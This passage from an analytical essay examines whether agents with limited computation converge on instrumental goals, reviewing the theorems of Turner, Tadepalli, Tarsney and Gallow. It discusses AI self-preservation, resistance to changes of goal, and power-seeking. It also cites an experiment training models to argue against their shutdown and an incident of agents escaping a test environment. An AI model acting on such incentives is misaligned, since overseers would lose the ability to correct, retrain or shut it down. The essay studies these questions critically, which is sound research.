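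The evidence that people used these subgoals when travelling is weaker. When a journey had several shortest routes, the route a person had taken agreed with the subgoal they later named 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. The two measurements were several minutes apart, which may have weakened the link. The instructions also suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people choose than about how often they set any.

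### A second source of convergence?

The journeys in the formula could belong to one agent or to many agents with different final goals. If *p*(*s*, *g*) describes the goals that agents in some environment might have, the formula gives the subgoals that are most useful on average across those goals. Bounded agents might therefore converge on certain means partly because those means are easy to plan with.

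Much of this convergence would happen without limits on computation, since an ideal agent also has to cross the only bridge. The limits add to it when they lead agents to take a longer route. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 8 units of planning, while a route through the railway station takes 12 steps but only 2 units of planning, because the agent already knows most of it. If a step and a unit of planning count equally, a bounded agent should go through the station, for a total of 14 instead of 18. An ideal agent, for which only steps count, should take the direct route. If the same is true of many other destinations, bounded agents with unrelated aims will keep meeting at the station, even though ideal agents with the same aims would not.

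Money may attract bounded agents in a similar way. An agent that saves money can put off working out exactly which goods it will need, and a bounded agent has more to gain from that than an ideal one. (An ideal agent would often want money too, because it may lack evidence about its future needs or have nobody to barter with.)

I would not put much weight on this second source without better evidence, and the reasons lie in the formula itself.

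Correa and colleagues tested the reuse of subgoals across destinations in one small network, which is very different from reuse across final goals. An agent also has most reason to store the subgoals that suit its own tasks. The chess robot will probably store "control the centre of the board", which doesn't help with making paperclips. Agents that search differently or know different routes will store different subgoals even in the same environment. The formula also selects subgoals that are familiar and on the way, such as a café, whether or not they give the agent power.

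### When a subgoal outlives its reason

Suppose the chess robot adopted a rule to guard its plug when the chance of being unplugged was 10 per cent. The roboticist then moves away and the chance falls to 1 per cent, so following the rule now makes the robot lose one game in every hundred. The robot has evidence of the move, but working out what it implies takes as much computing time as half a game. The robot should do that work only if it thinks the danger has more likely than not passed. Until then it has good reason to keep guarding a plug that is unlikely to be pulled, whereas an ideal agent with the same evidence would stop at once.

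The problem is worse if the robot stores the rule without the reason. A robot that recorded "guard the plug because the roboticist keeps reaching for it" could reconsider when the roboticist leaves, but one that recorded only "guard the plug" would have no cue to do so, and might behave just like an agent that values guarding for its own sake. One way to test whether it does value guarding for its own sake is to show it that guarding no longer wins it any games, since an agent should then drop a merely instrumental goal. But if the robot has no routine for acting on that information, the distinction makes little practical difference.

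Bratman considers a similar worry about people, that sticking to a plan because doing so is usually best can turn into a kind of worship of habit. He answers that if it is obvious to you that you would do better to reconsider, and you have no special reason to distrust your judgement, you must reconsider, whatever your habits are. He suspects that the designer of a machine need not accept this limit. The designer can build in whichever habits work best over the long run, even if they sometimes make the machine carry out a plan that has become obviously pointless.

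He illustrates the difference with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but not kill you. The money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. You can foresee that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, so you will find it hard to form the intention. A machine built to stick to its plans could win the money, and would then drink the toxin. Commitment helps here for reasons unrelated to saving computation, so even a designer with unlimited computing power might build a machine that keeps to its plans after the reasons for them are gone.

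### Preserving a final goal

The usual argument for goal preservation is that the chess robot would judge a change of goal by its current goal, as it would any other action, and so would resist the change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a version of this for agents that modify themselves only when doing so strictly increases their expected utility.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A chess robot that judged each future by the goal it would have then might switch to an easier goal, such as losing. A robot that didn't foresee how a new goal would change its play would have no reason to avoid adopting one. Limited computation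 makes this failure of foresight more likely.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* raises another objection to the argument. Until the robot gives up chess, it has not failed to pursue its goal. Afterwards, winning at chess is no longer its goal, so it doesn't fail then either. It therefore never fails to take the means to a goal it has. This is a serious objection to calling the change irrational. It is less useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that always maximises expected utility by its current utility function, because such an agent would evaluate the switch as an action and reject it.

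### Agents that misjudge their own changes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that is only nearly ideal in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and the weight it gives to each step is *γ* times the weight of the one before, where *γ* is a discount factor below 1. An *ε*-optimizer is an agent whose choice has an expected discounted utility at most *ε* below that of the best available choice. Limited computation is one possible cause of such errors, though the model does not represent computation directly.

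They prove that by step *t*, the agent's changes to itself may have reduced the utility it can expect from then on by as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

compared with going back to its original policy. The proof is short. A loss of *δ* from step *t* onwards counts as only *γ*^(*t*−1)*δ* at the start, and the agent's initial choice is good enough as long as that amount is no more than *ε*. The other term is the most utility that any agent could lose. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

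| Step | Largest possible expected loss from then on (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

For example, an agent could earn 1 unit at each of its first 44 steps and then switch to a policy that never earns anything again. Measured from the start, this mistake reduces discounted utility by only 0.097, so the agent still counts as a 0.1-optimizer. If *ε* is zero, the expected loss is also zero, as Everitt and colleagues found for ideal agents.

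Other kinds of error do not grow this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or too much impatience. If the utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, the agent in this example can lose at most 0.2, whether we measure from step 1 or step 1,000. Such an agent never makes a change that looks bad by its own standards, so it also will not correct its utility function.

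### Which conclusions survive?

The exponential growth comes from discounting. If the agent weighted every step equally over a fixed period, a later loss would count in full from the start, and the same proof would limit it to *ε*. Tětek and colleagues leave a full analysis of that case to future work. They also note that designers may introduce discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, so a bounded agent may need it. An agent that really cares less about later steps has lost almost nothing by its own standards, but the loss matters to people who will still depend on it at step 45.

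Self-modification is also less essential to the result than it seems. A fixed program with a clock could work well for 44 steps, then stop, and still be within 0.1 of the best when judged from the start. A fixed program is safer only if we assume that it stays close to the best in every situation it may later reach. A self-modifying program that meets this condition can still replace itself with one that doesn't.

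Several other assumptions make the worst case possible without making it likely. The agent can rewrite itself completely at any step, its utility function neither rewards nor penalises doing so, and nobody corrects it. If people instead restored the original program every ten steps, and it was always within 0.1 of the best when they did, the largest possible loss would be about 0.26. A self-modification penalty greater than *ε* would also stop such a program from ever making the first change. The theorem concerns the most damaging errors that *ε* allows, so it does not estimate the effect of ordinary ones. It shows only that being nearly ideal at the start does not guarantee that an agent will preserve its goals or its competence.

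The model also leaves out agents that reason about their own fallibility. Tětek and colleagues suggest that such agents might be more reluctant to modify themselves. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 90 games, and someone offers it a rewrite that would raise this to 92 but has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting its goal, so that it never plays chess again. Installing the rewrite untested yields 87.4 wins on average. Testing it first, with a test that reliably detects corruption, would yield 91.9, minus the games lost to the computing time the test takes. If the robot would lose three games that way, the average falls to 88.9, so it should refuse the rewrite, even though there was a 95 per cent chance that it would have helped. An ideal agent that could read the code would know whether the rewrite was safe without testing it. Limited foresight can therefore make an agent worse at preserving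 its goals and, if the agent knows about the limit, more resistant to changes, including good ones.

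## Do the power-seeking theorems hold for agents that do not optimise?

Several theorists have treated survival, information and resources as forms of power, and tried to prove that agents with most goals will seek it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments the best policy for most goals keeps the agent's options open. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build on its model. But an optimal policy is what an ideal agent follows, so the proof does not directly cover an agent that has to limit its computation.

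### Measuring what an agent can do

The model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent knows which one. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent aims to maximise total reward, with later rewards discounted by the factor *γ*. Turner and colleagues vary only the reward function and ask how the best action changes.

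They measure how much an agent can do from a state *s* by its POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

The starred *V* is the total reward an agent with reward function *R* would collect from *s* onwards if it always acted optimally. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. It then averages over a range of reward functions and rescales the result to a reward per step.

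Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. A state that the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can move to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3. With *k* such states, its POWER is *k*/(*k*+1), the average value of the best of *k* options, as in the example with 100 options. A robot that can choose among 100 such states therefore has a POWER of 0.990, while a switched-off robot has 0.5.

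### What "most reward functions" means

These figures depend on how likely each reward function is, and nobody knows what goals future agents will have. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reward function with rearranged versions of itself.

Suppose an agent can go left, which ends in state L, or right, where it can then choose between states M and N. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 10, 5 and 0 among the three states. Going left is best in two of them and going right in four. More generally, if a reward function makes left best, swapping the rewards of L and M makes right best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so right is best for at least as many of them as left is. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the right branch can't lose.

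When Turner and colleagues write that a result holds for most reward functions, they mean that, for every reward function, at least as many of its arrangements favour the result as oppose it. This is a count of arrangements, not a probability. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the arrangements people actually use may be unusual.

The proof requires the right branch to contain a copy of the left one, meaning a set of prospects that would match the left branch's if we relabelled the states. Having more final states on the right is not enough. Suppose going right offers only two gambles, a 70 per cent chance of M with a 30 per cent chance of N, or the reverse. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, four of the six ways of assigning them to the states favour going left, because a certain 9 is better than a 70 per cent chance of 10.

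The results that apply most widely concern agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For example, in the game Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. If going left means dying at once, it leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with scoring points.

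Such an agent may still enter some states that few goals would have it stay in. For example, a robot may stop for a while in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. It avoids shutdown because it can't reach any other state from there.

### When the powerful option is a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

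A small building can produce the same numbers. A robot at the entrance can go into an office or a corridor. From the office, it can stay or walk on into the corridor. The corridor leads to two other rooms where the robot can stay, but not back to the office. The robot can therefore end up in any of three rooms if it enters the office, but only two if it goes straight to the corridor. Each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the one it values most. For a third of its possible goals, that room is the office. For the other two thirds, the robot should go straight to the corridor, because passing through the office would only delay it.

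POWER is an average over goals, so a few goals that gain a lot from an option can raise it. Whether most optimal agents would take an action depends only on how many goals favour it over the alternative. An action can therefore lead to more POWER even when most optimal agents wouldn't take it.

### Two actions that the agent will never find

Turner and colleagues use a lottery example to introduce an appendix on agents that cannot compute their best policy. There is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery.

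The agent in the appendix first goes left or right, then chooses one of 10^(10^10) actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, there are three final states. One action leads to the first, one leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third.

The agent can simulate any action but has no other description of its environment. Even if it had run a billion billion simulations a second since the Big Bang, it would have tried fewer than 10^36 actions, so it has practically no chance of finding the two hidden ones. An agent with unlimited computation would find them by simulating every action, so the real agent lacks computation rather than evidence.

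To measure what such an agent can do, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the one the agent would really use for each reward function, written pol(*R*):

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R,\,s'}\big[V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R)}(s',\gamma)\big]$$

Here *s′* is the next state. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this measure equals ordinary POWER. With rewards uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and an agent that cares about the long run, the best move differs between the two measures.

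| Agent | POWER after going left | POWER after going right | Share of goals that favour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 2/3 | 3/4 | 40% |
| Agent that cannot find the hidden actions | 2/3 | 1/2 | 67% |

The last column comes from counting the final states each agent can reach. An ideal agent can reach five, three of them on the right, so its favourite is on the right for 60 per cent of goals. The bounded agent can reach only three, two of them on the left, so its favourite among those is on the left for most goals. Convergence therefore persists in this example, but towards the left instead of the right. Anyone who counted all the options that exist, instead of only those the agent could find, would predict the wrong direction.

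The same reversal happens with far fewer actions. Suppose the agent has to explore before it learns its goal, and each simulation subtracts 0.0001 from its result. Finding two hidden actions among *N* takes about 2*N*/3 simulations on average, and finding both raises POWER on the right from 1/2 to 3/4, which is 1/12 more than the agent could have on the left. The search is well worth doing with 100 actions, but with more than about 1,250 the agent should go left, because the simulations would subtract more than 1/12 on average.

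An agent can also gain power by learning, without moving. At the starting state, POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that has learned how to reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 for one that knows how to reach all five, so most of the gain comes from learning to reach the easy ones.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent optimises. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter *θ*, typically a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent will choose an outcome from a given set. The procedure is retargetable from a set *A* to a set *B* if some permutation *φ* of the parameter always reverses a preference for *A*:

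$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;p(A\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)<p(B\mid\varphi\cdot\theta)$$

The pairing argument from the fork in the path then applies, so at least as many arrangements of the parameter favour *B* as favour *A*. If *n* different permutations reverse the preference, and never produce the same arrangement twice, at least *n* times as many arrangements favour *B*. This strengthens the earlier theorem, which showed only that at least as many arrangements favour the larger side as the smaller.

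Their main illustration reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. *A* contains only dying, and *B* contains eating either fruit. There are again six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and each of the three columns below covers two of them.

| How Pac-Man chooses an outcome | Chance of surviving if death is worth 10 | If death is worth 5 | If death is worth 0 |
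|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisily: each outcome's chance is proportional to *e*^utility | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Satisfices: random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Draws two outcomes at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the better | 44% | 67% | 89% |
| Picks an outcome at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always dies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

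The optimiser, the noisy chooser and the agent that draws twice each favour survival in four of the six arrangements and death in two. The satisficer favours survival in two and is evenly split in the other four, so it also meets the condition because it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for agents that minimise utility, and for any other rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the larger set contains copies of the smaller one.

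The table also shows that, averaged over the six arrangements, every procedure except the one that always dies survives exactly two times in three. A procedure whose choice doesn't depend on the outcomes' labels chooses each outcome equally often on average, and two of the three outcomes involve survival. This is why the result extends easily to agents that do not optimise, and why satisfying the theorem is no evidence that an agent values survival as a means to something else.

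### Random choosers and fixed habits

The agent that picks an outcome at random never uses its utility function, yet on average it survives as often as the optimiser does. Picking a random outcome is very different from making random moves. Turner and Tadepalli liken the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

If reaching the apple takes 20 correct turns in a row, with four directions to choose from each time, a player that moves at random has about one chance in a trillion of getting there. A player that picks the apple as its target at random and then reaches it must be able to work out those 20 turns. The theorem is about which outcome the agent selects, and it assumes the agent can do the planning needed to reach that outcome. For a bounded agent, that planning may be most of the computation.

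An agent that runs into the ghost out of fixed habit is not retargetable, because changing its parameter doesn't change what it does. An agent that habitually goes for the apple ignores the parameter too, but it still meets the definition, because no parameter makes it prefer death and so there is no such preference to reverse. A chess robot that guarded its plug out of habit, whatever its final goal, would also meet the definition.

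The parameter doesn't have to be a goal either. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples amounts to a dial with six settings, where only setting 1 leads to death. The other five favour survival, but we can't use that proportion to predict the behaviour of a machine whose designer deliberately set the dial to 1.

### Does limited computation make an agent harder to retarget?

Limits on computation do not break the symmetry on their own. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 options require it to stay switched on. An ideal agent chooses one of those 90 for 90 per cent of its possible goals. An agent that evaluates only nine options does the same if it picks the nine at random, because it is equally likely to end up with any of the 100.

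The symmetry breaks if some options take more work to evaluate than others. Suppose evaluating one of the ten still subtracts 0.01, but evaluating one of the 90 subtracts 0.05, because plans that keep the agent running for longer have more steps to work through. The agent should then start with the ten easy options and take the first worth at least 0.859. If none is worth that much, it should evaluate the harder options only if the best of the ten is worth less than 0.684, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

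| Utility lost per easy evaluation | Utility lost per hard evaluation | Share of goals for which the agent picks an option that requires staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 72% |
| 0 | 0 | 90% |

As its computation gets faster, this agent behaves more like the ideal one. The slowest agent differs so much from the ideal only because the options that require staying on happen to be the hard ones. If the other ten were hard instead, the slowest agent would almost never reach them, and it would choose to stay on for nearly 100 per cent of goals. That could well be the more realistic case when nobody is trying to shut the agent down, since in most of the plans that come to mind first, the agent keeps running.

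Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable. They discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and rarely scores points. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the first room. Rewards in other rooms therefore never affect what it learns, so rearranging them can't make the player go there. If an algorithm can explore three more rooms but stays in the first because keys earn more than swords, swapping those two rewards will make it leave to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far more of the game, to be more retargetable still.

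This argument is based on the layout of the game, not on an experiment, but it fits the table above. It also led them to explain in 2022 that training agents was not yet dangerous, since the agents of the time could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. That is less reassuring now, because the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 had no trouble with long sequences of actions, although they were after a test score and were not resisting shutdown.

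An agent that can't look far ahead may even tend to choose death over survival. Suppose only one of the five moves at the start of the game avoids death. An agent that compares only the five screens it would see next will choose a fatal move for four fifths of the arrangements of its reward function. An agent that can plan to the end of the game compares final screens instead, and it can reach nearly all of those only by making the safe move first. Turner and Tadepalli accept that an agent retargetable only over its immediate actions seems less worrying, but point out that it would also be less useful.

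### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney does not use Markov decision processes but still assumes an ideal agent. The agent moves through a decision tree, in which its choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Any strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent is more powerful at one point in the tree than at another if it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

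In the simplest case, the larger set contains everything in the smaller set and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to take the branch that leads to the larger set. If its favourite lottery is in the smaller set, it can get that lottery on either branch, but for some goals the favourite is only in the larger set. Survival fits this case if a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the lottery it would have got by being destroyed. Free information also fits, as in Good's theorem.

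A stronger conclusion follows if the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. The agent can then take any lottery it could have had before and shift a little more probability from any possible outcome to any other, so any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will certainly prefer the larger set. Money, energy and computing power may be rough examples of resources that expand the set in this way, though Tarsney admits that treating them so involves quite a bit of idealisation.

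If the two branches lead to different outcomes and the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set. It is strictly more likely to do so if the larger set also extends beyond the copy in every direction.

Many pairs of options don't fit any of these descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with random goals are likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

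| Agent's goal | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The branch a random agent is more likely to take therefore depends on how common each kind of goal is, and calling one branch more powerful would not help us predict it.

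The theory predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and positions close to it are nearly as good. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and a failed attempt to get it is worth 0. An agent that can expect 0.5 without trying should try whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, while one that can expect 0.95 should try only when its chance is above 95 per cent. Tarsney thinks that convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can come close to absolute power.

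Even absolute power might be of limited use to a bounded agent. Suppose the code for a safe is the smaller prime factor of a very long number printed on the door. Dialling the right digits is one of the agent's possible strategies, so "the safe opens" is one of its lotteries, even if the agent has no hope of finding the factor. One way to fix this is to treat the unknown factor as random. The agent's set then contains only the lotteries it can deliberately pick out, and factoring the number would enlarge the set. Tarsney similarly counts extracting more from existing evidence as a way of acquiring information. With this change, a bounded agent's power depends on its reasoning skill as well as its position in the tree.

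### The agent's later choices

How good a position is depends on what the agent will do there. In Turner and colleagues' main theorems, a state's value is the reward that an optimal policy would collect from it. Tarsney values a branch by the best lottery on it, and assumes the agent is certain it will keep maximising expected utility at every later choice. Under these assumptions, having more options never makes an ideal agent worse off, but a fallible agent may not choose the best one.

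Suppose one branch leads to a single option worth 0.8, and another leads to the same option and 99 others worth 0.4 each. The agent chooses noisily and is 55 times as likely to pick the good option as any particular bad one. On the second branch, it will pick the good option only 36 per cent of the time and can expect about 0.54. With nine bad options instead of 99, it would expect about 0.74, which is still less than the 0.8 it would get on the first branch.

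An agent that knows it will choose badly should take the branch with the single option, but one that wrongly expects to choose well will prefer the larger branch if even one of the extra options is worth slightly more than 0.8. So the theorems may describe overconfident bounded agents better than ones that understand their own limits.

Turner and Tadepalli's result for noisy choosers is consistent with this. Such a chooser picks directly among the final outcomes, so here it would pick one of the 99 bad options 64 per cent of the time. It tends to end up in the larger set only because there are so many bad options to pick by mistake.

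A simple precaution restores much of the original argument. If the agent notes the 0.8 option before it takes the larger branch, and can follow the note without looking at anything else, it loses only the effort of keeping and reading the note. It can then consider the extra options when it has time. Extra options can do the most harm to agents that can't store a decision or can't stop themselves from reconsidering it.

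### Turner's later reservations

Turner and colleagues cautioned from the start that machines rarely learn optimal policies, and that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They still expected their main conclusions to generalise. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes both sets of theorems, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent machine an incentive to take over the world.

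The dissertation also answers the objection that computational complexity rules this out. Turner replies that, by the same reasoning, Hitler could not have conquered the world because planning the supply lines would have required solving NP-hard problems efficiently. This is a good answer to the claim that agents with limited computation can't become very powerful, but it doesn't help to show that most of them would try.

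Turner has since changed his mind about part of this work. A fellow researcher objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computation, so studying such policies could mislead people about real agents. Turner answered that it was reasonable to start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from reality mattered. He later wrote that the critic had been right, that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and that failing to listen had made his own work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems offer interesting insight into agents that use an internal utility function to choose among plans they have represented internally. A bounded planner could be such an agent, though the theorems would then apply only to the plans it thinks of.

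Turner's other reservation is that the 2021 paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that changes the agent during training, and the trained agent may not value it. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote to their later paper, which Turner thinks makes this mistake to a lesser degree. If a training procedure produced much the same habits whatever rewards its designers used, rearranging the rewards would not rearrange the agent's goals, and counting arrangements would tell us little about what the agent will do. Researchers could check this by training the same system many times in a simulated environment, attaching the same rewards to different outcomes each time, and counting how often its behaviour changes to match.

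## Will a bounded agent find and act on the shared incentives?

The power-seeking theorems describe at most what an agent would choose among the plans it has thought of. Thinking of a plan and checking that it would work both take computation. A bounded agent may therefore never discover that it has good reason to protect itself or gather resources.

### From useful to pursued

Suppose a secure plug would help the chess robot win. To predict that the robot will secure its plug, we need five more premises:

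1. The benefit outweighs what the robot would have to give up, counting all its goals.
2. The robot considers plans for securing the plug.
3. It works out one of these plans well enough to see that it is better than simply playing chess.
4. Its planning determines what it does.
5. It keeps to the plan until the plug is secure.

An ideal agent satisfies the last four automatically, but a bounded agent can fail at any of them.

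The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a similar list for the extreme case of an AI system that tries to take over the world. He points out that a language model may be able to write a good plan without using plans to choose its own actions, and that people often resolve to go to the gym and then don't.

He also distinguishes two reasons why an agent might not consider a plan. One is that the agent would reject it anyway. If someone asks you to fetch coffee, you don't consider seizing control of the country to make sure of getting it, and this saves you pointless thought because you would reject the idea at once. The other is that the agent has missed a plan it would have acted on. A thief with no conscience might never think of robbing the flat next door, which is a mistake by his own standards because he would do it if the idea came up. The two cases look alike from outside, but with more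 time to think, only the thief would behave differently.

### When is a plan worth looking for?

Guarding the plug was worth eight games to the robot when the chance of unplugging was 10 per cent. Suppose now that the robot doesn't know how to guard it, but has an idea for a plan with *n* steps, all of which have to work. Each step has a 90 per cent chance of being workable, independently of the others, and checking a step takes as much computing time as 0.2 games. The robot can't simply try the plan, because a failed attempt would get it unplugged for good. It therefore checks the steps in order and gives up at the first one that won't work. The net value of checking is

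$$8(0.9)^n-0.2\cdot\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}=10(0.9)^n-2$$

The first term on the left is the gain multiplied by the chance that every step works. The second is the average number of steps the robot checks, multiplied by 0.2 games per step.

| Steps in the plan | Average gain | Average computing time | Net value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.72 | 0.82 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 1.30 | 1.49 |
| 15 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 0.06 |
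| 30 | 0.34 | 1.92 | −1.58 |

An ideal agent would gain from any plan that worked, whatever its length, but the bounded robot should ignore plans with more than 15 steps, even though some of them would save it from being unplugged.

Faster hardware extends this limit slowly. A robot ten times as fast should check plans of up to 35 steps, and one a hundred times as fast should check plans of up to 56. Raising the gain from eight games to 80 has the same effect as making the robot ten times faster, so an agent with a lot at stake has reason to look much further ahead. Better judgement also extends the limit, since a robot that only thought of steps with a 99 per cent chance of working should check plans of up to 33 steps at its original speed.

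The robot also has to come up with the idea. Suppose one idea in ten is a ten-step plan of this kind, the rest are useless, and it takes 0.2 games to think of each idea and recognise which sort it is. The average idea is then worth 0.15 games, less than the 0.2 it takes to produce, so the robot shouldn't start looking. But if the robot came across the same plan in a document about earlier robots, it should check the plan. So whether a bounded agent acts on an instrumental reason can depend on what it happens to read.

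### Behaviour that the agent did not work out

The robot doesn't have to do this search itself. Checking the 30-step plan takes 1.92 games and gains 0.34 on average, so a single robot would lose more than it gained. If a designer checked the plan once for six robots in the same position, the total gain would be 2.04 games, which is more than the check takes. Evolution produced insects' escape responses in this way, and training can do something similar for a machine. A machine can also copy the behaviour from human writing, or follow a rule that someone else stored in it.

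This is a good reply to the claim that the difficulty of the search rules out instrumental behaviour, but it depends on three conditions. First, the training must include situations in which the behaviour pays off, or text that depicts it. A robot that has only played uninterrupted games has had no chance to learn to resist being unplugged. Second, training must reinforce the behaviour or at least not remove it, and developers who notice a system resisting shutdown will usually try to train it not to. Third, the behaviour must carry over to situations that differ from those in training.

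*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) offers some evidence that self-preservation learned from short training examples can carry over to longer conversations. It describes fine-tuning models, which means training existing models further, on single exchanges in which an AI system argues against shutdown by listing what would be lost, such as unfinished work and its familiarity with its users. The researchers tested the trained models in 36 scenarios. In each, another model talked to the trained one for up to eight turns about such things as shutdown or replacement, and a third model scored the result from 1 to 10. In one scenario, a university help-desk assistant scored 8 for arguing clearly for its own continuation during an account migration, although it neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone. Training supplied the arguments for self-preservation,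 so the models didn't need to discover them. But the researchers chose the training examples deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

The reply supports instrumental convergence only if training produces the behaviour in systems with many different final goals, and does so because the behaviour helps achieve those goals. If two models plead for their survival because both learned from the same science fiction, their goals don't explain the similarity. We would then expect them to plead just as much when survival didn't help them achieve their goals.

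### What can we predict from random desires?

Even for an ideal agent, researchers disagree about whether the benefits of survival or power usually outweigh what the agent must give up. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we draw at random. We have no reason to expect Sia to prefer one possible outcome to another, and knowing how much it likes one doesn't help us predict how much it likes the rest.

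Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Sia picks an act only if Sia prefers it to every alternative, so in a one-off choice no act has more than a 50 per cent chance of being picked. Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts has a chance of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), so with three acts the chance is always between 25 and 50 per cent.

Within these limits, Gallow finds that Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. If Sia's desires for outcomes follow bell curves with the same standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of its expected utility for act *A* is

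$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where *P_A*(*W*) is the probability that *A* leads to outcome *W*. This equals *σ* for an act with a certain outcome, but only 0.71*σ* for a coin toss between two outcomes, because a good outcome and a bad one partly cancel. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia can choose a certain outcome or either of two coin tosses, all with different possible results, it will choose the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. Gallow points out that this could count against self-improvement, since an agent may not be able to foresee what it would do with a better mind.

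Sia also favours acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it sees a different prize on each of ten days and may take only one. It will decline the first prize 90 per cent of the time, because its favourite is nine times as likely to be among the others. This bias is strong, but it can work against survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Most plans begin with roulette, so Sia is much more likely to play than not.

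Sia's last bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will choose between prizes *a* and *b* if it keeps its present desires, and will certainly take *a* if it changes them. There are then three possible outcomes: *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia will keep its desires two thirds of the time, because doing so lets it pick the better prize later. An agent too limited to tell which prize it preferred would have to pick at random, and would keep its desires only half the time.

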